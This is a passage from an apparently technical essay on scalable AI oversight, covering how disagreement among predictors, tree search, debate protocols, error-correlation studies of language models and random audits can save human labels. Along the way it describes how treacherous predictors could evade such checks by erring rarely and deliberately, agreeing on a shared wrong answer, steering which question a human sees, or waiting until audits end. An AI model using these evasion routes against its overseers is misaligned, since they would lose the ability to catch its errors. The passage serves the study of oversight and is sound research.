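By the same arithmetic, if a treacherous predictor plans to err on only one question in a million, a search through a list of 1,000 will miss that error 99.9% of the time. The remedy therefore resolves common disagreements in advance but leaves most of the rare, deliberate ones. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano wanted to create potentially problematic questions before a failure could be catastrophic. He told Taylor that her technique couldn't quite do this, though the overseer might force the invented questions to resemble ones that would really appear.

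### A single predictor with no visible rivals

All these rules compare several predictors, but a neural network doesn't provide a set of alternatives. Asking humans the questions it is least certain about is a poor substitute, because its uncertainty doesn't measure how far it is from a good predictor.

Suppose that the predictor is secretly a weighted mixture of hypotheses. Hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives probability pᵢ to "approve". Let H(p) be the uncertainty of a yes/no answer with probability p, measured in bits, so that H(1/2) = 1 and H(0) = H(1) = 0. The average amount that a label reveals about which hypothesis is right is

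$$I = H\!\left(\sum_i w_i p_i\right) - \sum_i w_i H(p_i).$$

The overseer can calculate the first term from the predictor's output, but needs the list of hypotheses to calculate the second. In the table below, the gap is the predictor's expected log loss minus that of the good hypothesis.

| What the hypotheses predict | Predictor's probability of "approve" | Its uncertainty | Average information from a label | Gap to the good hypothesis |
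|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50%, because the engineer's choice is a coin toss | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Half the weight is certain of "approve", half of "reject" | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The good hypothesis, with weight 1/1,024, is certain of "reject"; the rest are certain of "approve" | 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 0.011 bits | 10 bits |

The first two rows look identical to an overseer, but a label helps in only one of them, where it settles the dispute. In the third row, the predictor is almost certain and badly wrong, so an overseer who asked about the least certain questions first would ask about this one last.

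Christiano lets the overseer ask the predictor conditional questions, which could separate the first two rows. Suppose the engineer approves a change and later judges it again without remembering her first answer. The predictor should give a 50% chance of a second approval in the first row and 100% in the second. But nobody can check these conditional predictions unless the engineer actually judges a change twice, and a treacherous hypothesis could get them wrong on purpose. Christiano says none of the standard measures for guiding active learning seems to work in the worst case.

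### Following a dispute down a tree

Christiano also objected that, in the systems he had in mind, each answer implicitly depends on a very large number of other answers. Most of the questions behind those answers never arrive in a stream. Taylor replied with a way to find the relevant disagreement when two predictors give different answers to the main question.

Suppose a software release contains 1,048,576 (2²⁰) small edits, and the overseer wants to know how many the engineer would reject. Predictor A predicts three, predictor B predicts four, and one of them is perfect. The overseer asks both for a count for each half of the release, picks a half on which they differ, and repeats the process on that half.

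| Step | Edits still in dispute | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 524,289 to 786,432 | 1 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 777,421 | 0 | 1 |

If a predictor's two halves don't add up to its previous count, the overseer can discard that predictor without a label. If both predictors are consistent but their totals differ, they must disagree on at least one half, so there is always a disputed half to split next. After 20 steps they disagree about a single edit. The engineer judges that edit, and her label eliminates A or B.

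The search takes 40 additional predictions from each predictor and one label. Having the engineer check every edit would take 1,048,576 labels. At the oncologist's rate of $500 per label, that would cost about $524 million, compared with $500 for the search's one label. If A and B disagree about only one edit, random checks would need about 524,000 labels on average to find it.

With 100 predictors, the overseer repeats the search as long as any two survivors have different totals. The overseer still needs at most 99 labels, however large the tree is. For the tree of about 10³⁰ questions on prime numbers, each search would take at most 100 steps.

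Taylor's general version also covers questions that a human breaks up by judgement. The human either answers a question X or replaces it with two questions, Y and then Z, where Z comes with the answer to Y. The answer to Z is also the answer to X. If two predictors disagree about X, they must disagree about what the human would do with X, about Y, or about Z. A dispute about what the human would do goes to the human, while a dispute about Y or Z is broken down the same way one level down. A tree of depth 20 needs at most about 60 comparisons and only one human label.

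The search finds only errors that change the answer at the top. It also lets a treacherous predictor choose which of a million edits the engineer sees, which gives it 20 bits of influence. Taylor's method therefore requires that the questions in the tree be safe to ask a person. Christiano worried that a large enough tree would contain unsafe questions. Taylor replied that if a question is unsafe to ask a real human, most ways of asking it within the tree are probably unsafe too, and he withdrew the complaint.

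### Refereed computation

Cryptographers use the same search to check work by untrusted computers. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client with little computing power who gives the same task to several servers. The client is guaranteed to find the correct answer if even one server is honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If two servers start from the same state and finish with different results, they must first diverge at some step. A binary search finds that step, and a referee redoes only that one. For a computation with 1,048,576 steps, the search takes 20 rounds.

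The servers send cryptographic fingerprints of their intermediate results, which commit them to those results. The tree search needs similar protection if predictors can change their answers once they see where the search is heading.

Arun and colleagues apply the method to neural network training. They first find the training step at which two servers diverge, then the individual operation within it. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model. But if all the servers are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, just as an overseer with no honest predictor may trust a bad one.

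Two honest servers also have to produce identical results. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that forces a fixed order. The fixed order made training and running a language model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower. There is no comparable way to make an engineer's answers repeatable.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea to black-box objects, including AI models, and notes that the known protocols for delegated computation don't seem to apply directly to them.

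### Debate as a way to save labels

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a safety method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The tree of possible arguments may be exponentially large, but the judge sees only one path through it. A judge deciding where to go on holiday, for example, doesn't have to compare every destination. If Alice recommends Alaska, Bob can say that Bali is better. Alice can object that getting a passport takes too long, and Bob can reply that an expedited one takes only two weeks.

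Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read. For a computation with 2²⁰ simple steps, Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer, then three more bits for the disputed result and its two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s steps. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits in any debate, so there is little room for improvement.

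This proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. Real debaters can face an obfuscated argument, in which both know that there is an error but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob can show with a fast test that the number isn't prime, but if neither of them can find a factor, he doesn't know which range to challenge.

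The tree search has the same weakness, because it needs a predictor that is right about every sub-question on the path, not just the main question.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for whether they are true.
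3. Alice chooses one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim. After d levels, the human judges the final one.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicted the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's successive estimates. The last round compares his estimate with the human's judgement.

Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains little from the obfuscation.

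The main theorem has two parts. The first assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every sub-question and that her argument is ρ-stable. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a ρ-stable argument reaches the wrong conclusion with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are coordinated. Suppose that each assumption holds on all but a fraction γ of the questions. On all but 2γ of them, Alice's expected reward is then at least

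$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

however Bob behaves.

The second part limits what Alice can gain by being wrong. For any strategy she uses, some estimator Bob keeps her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's main answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. This part doesn't require stability. If Alice can support a true claim only with an unstable argument, the protocol may reject it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe way to fail.

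Together, the two parts mean that successful training leads to correct answers on almost all questions. This result holds on average over questions, and it requires Bob to adapt to whatever strategy Alice has chosen. It also requires that either answer to the main question have a proof that can be checked using human judgements, and that those judgements be correct.

Bob's computation grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), among other factors, where q is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten, so the method works only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

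The theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability. The result described here comes from the corrected version of July 2026.

### How much a fragile argument costs

Stability determines how many debates the overseer needs. The training signal becomes useful after on the order of ρ^d debates. In the software release example, an error in either half changes the total, so ρ = 2. At depth 20, that is about a million debates, about as many as there are edits.

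Majorities are less fragile. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one of them at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time, and ρ is about 4. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority, and ρ rises to 50.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) bases a simpler protocol on this calculation. Alice answers the sub-claims, and Bob calculates ρ from her answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that affect the conclusion most, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim.

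If Alice's main claim is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever her strategy. This bound holds for every question, which improves on prover-estimator debate, where the guarantee holds only on average. Honest play is also each side's best strategy, no matter what the other does.

When each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the bottom of the tree has 970,299 judgements. If ρ = 4, each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 191 debates, with one human judgement each, catch it with 95% probability. For the edits, with ρ = 2 and depth 20, the same confidence would take about 3.1 million debates, which is more human judgements than checking every edit would take.

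Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking. To be right 95% of the time with ρ = 4 and three levels, the checking side needs at least 58 queries. The tree search with A and B needed only one label because a perfect predictor already gives the human's answer for every edit.

In the tree search, the engineer reads an edit from a real release. In a debate, the judge reads sub-claims that one of the debaters wrote, which brings back the problem Taylor tried to avoid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that debaters could hide information in their sub-claims. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debaters who stay honest and on task can still disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

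## When the predictors agree and are wrong

Almost every method so far saves labels by trusting the predictors when they agree and asking a human only when they disagree. If all the predictors approve a software change that the engineer would reject, the overseer approves it without asking her. It penalizes no predictor, and it can make the same mistake again the next day. This can't happen if one predictor is perfect. Otherwise, even an overseer with low regret can make many such mistakes, because regret compares it with the best predictor, and mistakes they share cancel out.

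### Two predictors at 90% accuracy

Suppose two predictors are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and exactly one is wrong on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so they disagree only on the 18%.

If each predictor has error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the two rates are

$$\Pr[\text{both wrong}] = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p), \qquad \Pr[\text{disagree}] = 2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p).$$

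The table applies this to 10,000 questions. The overseer asks the engineer about every disagreement before answering, so it gives a wrong answer only when both predictors are wrong.

| Errors | Disagree | Both wrong | Labels | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 1% | 1,800 | 100 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 900 | 550 |
| Coordinated | 0% | 10% | 0 | 1,000 |

An overseer who chose the pair with the fewest disagreements would end up with the worst pair. The disagreement rate sets a lower limit on the predictors' average error rate, but no upper limit. At least one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on 9% of the questions, their average error rate is at least 4.5%.

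Predictors can agree on a wrong answer without communicating. Two copies of the same model make the same errors, and separate treacherous predictors could all follow the same simple rule, such as approving any change that contains a certain phrase.

Adding more predictors may not help much. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between predictors' errors could arise if about 5.3% of the questions were traps that fooled every predictor, and each predictor also erred independently on 5% of the rest. With 100 predictors, all of them would still be wrong on 5.3% of the questions, compared with 5.5% for two. On almost every question that wasn't a trap, at least one of the 100 would err, so asking humans about every disagreement would require labels for 94% of all questions. About nine in ten of the remaining unanimous answers would be wrong. Real errors won't divide so neatly into shared and independent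 ones, but adding predictors can't reveal an error that all of them make.

### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Agreement can show that predictors are accurate if nothing else would make them agree. Blum and Mitchell used this idea in 1998 for co-training, in which two predictors use different parts of the same example and each trains on the other's predictions. For a software change, one predictor might use only the code and the other only the written description.

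Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that agreement on unlabelled examples then limits each predictor's error. Take the questions on which the second predictor gives a particular answer, and let d be the share of them on which the first predictor gives a different one. Apart from sampling error, the first predictor's error rate on questions where that answer is correct is at most

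$$\frac{d}{1-2d},$$

provided that d is below one half for every possible answer. If d is 5%, the limit is 5.6%.

The proof requires the two parts to be independent once the label is known. For instance, among the changes the engineer would reject, the look of the code must not help predict the wording of the description. The label is then the only link between the predictors, and they can agree often only if both follow it closely. The condition has to hold for "reject" as well, which rules out two predictors that approve everything, but two that both reverse the right answer still satisfy it, so the overseer needs a few labels to find out whether they are reversed.

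A single dishonest programmer can break the independence by hiding a flaw in the code and writing a reassuring description of the program. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that the assumption is at best approximately true in practice. Balcan, Blum and Yang proved that co-training can succeed under a much weaker condition, "expansion", if each predictor has a strong enough learning algorithm. But independence is still the usual reason for trusting agreement. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) says that stronger independence makes agreement more likely to reflect the true label rather than a shared error. Two language models that read the same question in full have no separate views, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

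### Disagreement between retrained networks

The rate at which two predictors disagree can be surprisingly close to their error rate, seemingly even without separate views. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks of the same design. Each pair disagreed on new images about as often as each network was wrong, and measuring the disagreement took no labels. Nakkiran and Bansal had seen this in 2020 with networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting point or in the order of the examples.

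The table shows their averages over 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

| Difference between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point and training data | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting point only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Calibration can explain why two networks disagree as often as one network is wrong. A large collection of trained networks is calibrated if, on the questions where 80% of the networks answer "yes", the right answer is "yes" 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Where 80% answer "yes", two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. A randomly chosen network is also wrong 32% of the time, because it says "no" to 20% of the questions whose answer is "yes" (0.8 × 0.2) and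 "yes" to 80% of those whose answer is "no" (0.2 × 0.8). The same calculation works for every percentage, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate overall.

This theorem can't show that unanimous answers are safe, because it assumes calibration, which already implies that the right answer is "yes" whenever all the networks answer "yes". Even if calibration holds, an overseer with only two networks can't rely on their agreement. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions and disagree on 10%, they agree on the wrong answer for 5%.

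Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable when the overseer most needs it. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper. They had also tested networks on unfamiliar image styles, such as sketches after training on photographs. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

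### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It did this for each pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

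| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |

Two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question give the same answer, so no disagreement alerts the overseer. When a question has several wrong options, they may choose different ones and disagree. On Helm, which has three wrong options per question, models choosing wrong options at random would disagree on two thirds of their joint errors, but the real models disagreed on only 40%.

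Using models from different companies helps only a little. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and about 2 points more often on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are directly related.

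Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some firms shared a model, which accounts for part of the gap, and rejection by every firm isn't necessarily a mistake. Even so, a unanimous vote by 20 real models clearly carries far less information than one by 20 independent models.

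Random choice may be too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it uses the remaining models to estimate how plausible each question's wrong answers are, and counts only the agreement beyond what that plausibility predicts. The correction helps explain why models fail together, but a shared error harms an overseer just as much when it comes from a plausible wrong answer as when it comes from a shared quirk of training.

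The format of a test can also produce patterns in the errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that the largest pattern, apart from some models being better overall, was a preference for particular answer letters. It came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. He was testing for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, so his result doesn't contradict the overlap on individual questions. It suggests that anyone measuring overlap should rotate the options.

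### Whether overlap grows with capability

In the two largest studies, more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%.

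Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured both how often models err on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer. Their measure compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

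Two independent yes/no predictors that are each 90% accurate agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the questions. A pair this accurate that agrees on 91% has κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, the same as the correlation in the middle row of the first table. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models give each option, so two models that each give the options nearly equal probability don't count as opposites when they choose different answers.

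The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, κ, the measure of overlap, rose strongly with accuracy. Overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

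Some newer results also show a large overlap in errors. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction. On the 500 everyday calculation problems in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), correlations between five models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

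One recent result points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models deviated from faithful responses on 62 tasks. The deviations of the weaker group had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. That lower figure comes from a single pair of models, and with 62 tasks its uncertainty range is about −0.13 to 0.36. The result is a good reason to measure the overlap between the particular models an overseer plans to use, but it is weak evidence against a trend across hundreds of models. Those models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain whether the trend has continued among the strongest current models.

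Possible causes of shared errors include overlapping training text and training one model on another's output. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), an audit by Kuai and colleagues linked both, along with similar alignment training methods, to dependence between model families.

Better models can leave fewer errors undetected even when their errors overlap more. Two weak models that are each wrong on 30% of yes/no questions, with an error correlation of 0.2, are both wrong on 13.2%. Two stronger models, with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong on 5.5%. However, the share of one model's errors that disagreement exposes falls from 56% to 45%. This share is (1 − ρ)(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation and p is the error rate. As p approaches zero, it approaches 1 − ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 it can't exceed one half, however accurate the models become.

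Shared errors also bias a model that grades others without knowing the right answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader accepted errors it shared with them. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grader marked those models wrong whenever they correctly answered a question it had missed. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. An overseer who replaced the engineer with another language model would face this bias on exactly the questions where agreement is unsafe.

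### Training predictors to differ

An overseer that trains its own predictors can try to make their errors less alike, but different training runs tend to find the same shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a data set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can label all of it correctly by looking at the background. A second network trained on the same data will probably learn the background too, and then both will call a cow on sand a camel.

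Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to label the training data correctly, but the heads also have to give different answers on a second set of images without labels, which must include cases like cows in the desert. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

The first term is each head's error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which is zero if one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A head that always reversed the first one's answer would disagree every time while relying on the same background, so simply rewarding disagreement would be a mistake. The last term discourages a head from giving the same answer to everything. The two λs set the balance between the terms.

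The overseer then gets labels for the images on which the heads differ most, usually 16, and keeps the head that scores best. This last step is disagreement-based querying, except that the predictors were trained to disagree.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with two heads on pictures of birds. In the training images, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify by the bird. With four labels from the new images, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128. On slides of tumour tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method.

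DivDis did much worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0%, while the best competing method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels that identified the groups. Without those labels, DivDis was ahead, 55.0% to 40.6%.

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, trains its predictors one after another. The first learns from the labelled data in the normal way. The second has to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples of a new kind. If the predictors give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to "yes", the penalty for agreeing on an example is

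$$-\ln\left[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\right].$$

If both give 90% to "yes", the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it only 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20.

The reasoning behind D-BAT uses disagreement to set an upper limit on error. Suppose that some rule fits all the existing labels and also correctly answers the new questions. The overseer doesn't know which rule it is, but the first predictor's error on the new questions can't be larger than its disagreement with the most different rule that fits the labels. The second predictor is an attempt to find that rule. If the most different rule disagrees with the first predictor on at most 2% of the new questions, the first predictor is wrong on at most 2% of them.

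That conclusion holds only if training found the most different rule, and Pagliardini and colleagues treat the result as an approximation. The 2007 test by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni applies the same logic to one question at a time.

Both methods need unlabelled questions on which the right rule and the shortcut give different answers. If no cow in the unlabelled images stands on sand, nothing in the training makes a head base its answer on the animal. The same problem arises for a treacherous predictor that is triggered by a rare signal, unless the signal appears in the unlabelled questions. An overseer also can't use either method on models it buys and can't retrain.

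Heads that give statistically independent answers are not suitable for the unanimity rule. If half the questions are "yes" and half are "no", two such heads disagree on half of them, so their average error rate is at least 25%. Training has to balance diversity against accuracy, and the overseer should expect to use the disagreement to choose one head and drop the rest.

### Auditing answers that nobody disputes

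The most direct remedy is to ask the engineer about some of the unanimous answers anyway. Suppose that a fraction e of them are wrong and the overseer checks n at random. The chance that all n checks find the answer correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which for small e is close to $e^{-en}$ with the base of natural logarithms in place of the first e. To avoid confusion, write it as exp(−en). Setting this chance to 5% gives en = ln 20 ≈ 3. After n clean checks, the overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about

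$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels, which cost $1.5 million at the oncologist's rate and about $250 at the price of the TikTok labels. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on how many questions the overseer answers. If checking n labels turns up one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if it turns up two, to about 6.3/n.

Large overlaps take far fewer checks to detect. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, both predictors are wrong on 5.5% of all questions, which is 6% of those they agree on. Fifty random checks of agreed answers would find at least one of these errors more than 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, only 1.2% of the agreed answers would be wrong, and 50 checks would find none of them about half the time.

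The 3/n rule assumes only that the engineer's answers count as correct and that the predictors can't tell which answers she will check. It holds for any predictors, however they were trained and however correlated their errors are.

The result applies only to the questions from which the overseer drew its sample. If the overseer makes all 3,000 checks in the first month, treacherous predictors can wait until the second month to give wrong answers. If it spreads the checks at random over a million agreed answers, the 0.1% limit covers all of them but still allows up to 1,000 wrong answers, and the checks would miss a single planned error with a probability of 99.7%. Audits can therefore show that shared errors are rare, but they are a poor defence against one error that destroys the backups.

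A failed check also proves that every predictor in the unanimous group is wrong on that question, so none of them is perfect and the guarantee of the unanimity rule no longer holds. The label doesn't change any predictor's share of the weight in Hedge, so the overseer has to respond in another way, such as by retraining the predictors or sending similar questions to the engineer.

Castro and colleagues' general rule has a 2% chance of asking about a unanimous answer. This does not reduce regret, but it provides an audit of those answers without extra labels. If the predictors always agreed, the rule would check about 200 of 10,000 questions, and finding no errors would put an upper bound of 1.5% on the shared error rate.

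### Why every answer needs some chance of a check

An overseer with some idea of where the shared errors lie can get more from each label by checking those questions more often. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this without biasing the result. Their method estimates an average over M items from a model's predictions and a limited number of labels. Let $f_i$ be the model's prediction for item i, $Y_i$ the true value and $\pi_i$ the chance of checking it. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the overseer does check it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

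$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right].$$

The overseer starts from the prediction and, for each item it checks, adds a correction. Dividing by $\pi_i$ is importance weighting again, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes it less precise. Each item's contribution to the variance grows with

$$(Y_i-f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right),$$

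so Zrnic and Candès set the chance of checking roughly in proportion to the error they expect the model to make. In their experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, this saved up to more than 80% of the labels that standard methods would need.

For an audit, $Y_i$ can be 1 if the agreed answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. In the simplest version, $f_i$ is always 0, so each error found counts as $1/\pi_i$ errors. Suppose 10,000 agreed answers include 9,000 about routine changes, nine of them wrong, and 1,000 about unusual changes, 50 of them wrong. The overseer doesn't know these numbers and can buy 1,000 labels.

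| Plan | Routine changes checked | Unusual changes checked | Average estimate of wrong answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 900 | 100 | 59 | 23 |
| More checks on unusual changes | 500 | 500 | 59 | 14 |
| No checks on routine changes | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

Checking at the same rate everywhere would take about 2,250 labels to match the second plan's precision. The third plan looks perfectly precise, but its estimate is wrong, and that estimate would be 50 even if all 9,000 routine answers were wrong. The formula can't correct for this because $\pi_i$ is zero for the routine changes, so no label from them enters the sum.

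Zrnic and Candès note that an ideal rule would never check answers the model gets right, since those checks add nothing, but an overseer can't identify those answers without labels. A strict rule of asking only about disagreements never checks questions on which the predictors agree, so its labels can't reveal how often they are wrong together, however many it collects. Using the models' own uncertainty to choose the checks can come close to the same failure, because the models may all be confident on a question they all get wrong.

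The overseer can prevent this by setting a minimum chance of checking for every question. If each agreed answer has at least a probability π of being checked and the audit finds no errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/π of the agreed answers are wrong. In the second plan above, routine changes have a 1 in 18 chance of being checked, so the upper bound after a clean audit would be about 54 wrong answers. With a minimum chance of 0.1%, it would be about 3,000. The confidence intervals of Zrnic and Candès are less useful when the audit finds no errors, because they rely on a large-sample approximation and would shrink to zero width in the simple version with $f_i = 0$.

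## What has been measured on language models and reward models

Most experiments on language models use disagreement to choose training data, not to decide which answers to give out. The predictors are usually reward models, which are meant to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. A label is a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Researchers use the labels to retrain the predictors, whereas the overseer in the earlier sections discards or down-weights predictors that were wrong. The bounds derived so far don't cover this retraining, so the evidence for label savings is experimental.

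The most important comparison is with labelling the same number of randomly chosen questions, because almost any method appears to save labels when compared with labelling everything.

### Three predictors and pairs of video clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them a score. People watched two clips of one to two seconds and chose the one they preferred. A reward model learned from these choices, and the programs learned to earn the reward it predicted. On the eight robot tasks, programs trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched those trained on the true score. The seven Atari games used 5,500 labels each, and the results were more mixed.

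To choose the clips, Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors on different random samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs as people would see, and asked about those on which the predictions varied most. They then repeated the experiments with random pairs, using labels calculated from the true score instead of human labels. Choosing by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that it helped on about three quarters of the tasks.

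The program received feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. Most of this reduction in feedback comes from using a reward model, which can score millions of steps that nobody watches, so an overseer who picks clips at random benefits from it too.

### Fine-tuned copies that disagree too little

Gleave and Irving tested the idea on a language model with 417 million parameters that predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. They hid the labels of 92,858 comparisons, and each method selected 4,096 to reveal. At each step, the method picked one of 16 random comparisons.

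Over five runs, none of three rules for choosing which comparison to ask about did significantly better than choosing at random. The first rule picked the comparison on which the model was least certain, the second picked the one on which the predictors varied most, and the third picked the one that a randomly chosen predictor scored highest.

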